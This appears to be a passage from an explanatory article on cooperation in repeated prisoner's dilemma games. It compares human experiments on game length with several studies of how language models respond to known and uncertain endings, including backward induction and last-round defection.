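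The experiment also tested why longer games produce more cooperation. A common explanation, which would fit Rubinstein's picture, is that people find it hard to reason back through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues compared eight-round games under the harder payoffs with four-round games under the easier ones. In both, grim play is worth trying if the partner has about a 40% chance of being grim, by the calculation in the example of doubt. First-round cooperation rates in the two games were statistically indistinguishable, mostly between 40% and 60%. At these lengths, the length of the game seems to matter because it changes what cooperation is worth, and the number of backward steps seems to add little. This supports Osborne, since the endless model leaves out the game's length.

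### Language models with known and unknown endings

Experiments with language models can vary what a player knows about when a game ends by changing the instructions. The first version of *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and compared the models' play with the backward-induction prediction for a game of at most 15 rounds. The comparison was invalid because, as the corrected version notes, the models had not been told about the horizon. Sustained cooperation can be an equilibrium for players who don't know when a game will end, so the models' cooperation in roughly nine rounds out of ten was not evidence of a large departure from theory.

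*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments in which the models did know the chance of an ending. With the same payoffs, grim cooperation is possible when the chance of ending after each round is 25% (δ = 0.75), but not when it is 75% (δ = 0.25). Google's Gemini almost always defected in the tournament with the 75% chance. In one exception, it wrongly calculated an expected length of four rounds instead of 1.33, and cooperated. This fits the idea that the perceived horizon determines behaviour, but it is only one case, and a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its choice. In the same passage, Gemini also praised tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's previous move, so it may partly have been repeating what it had read about the game.

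*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares repeated games that have a known final round with games that have a stated probability of continuing. An instruction-tuned model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the ending was uncertain. Smaller models responded the same way in both cases. No model carried out even the first step of backward induction, which is to defect in the last round. The larger model appears to react to the type of horizon without working through the rounds, which is close to how Rubinstein describes people. The result may not extend to more capable models, some of which defect in the last round in other tests.

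*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) analyses 7,668 games with ten rounds and a known end. One group of models still cooperated 57% of the time in the final round, compared with 10% to 20% for people in similar experiments. Another group cooperated more than 54% of the time in round nine and never in round ten. The paper interprets this sudden drop as a sign that these models have absorbed the logic of finite games. But that logic also requires defection in round nine, and the models applied it fully only to the last round. In Embrey and colleagues' experiment, people began defecting in earlier rounds as they played many games and adjusted to the defections they met. A model that starts each game with no record of previous ones cannot adjust in this way, so its drop in cooperation could stay at round ten however many games it plays.
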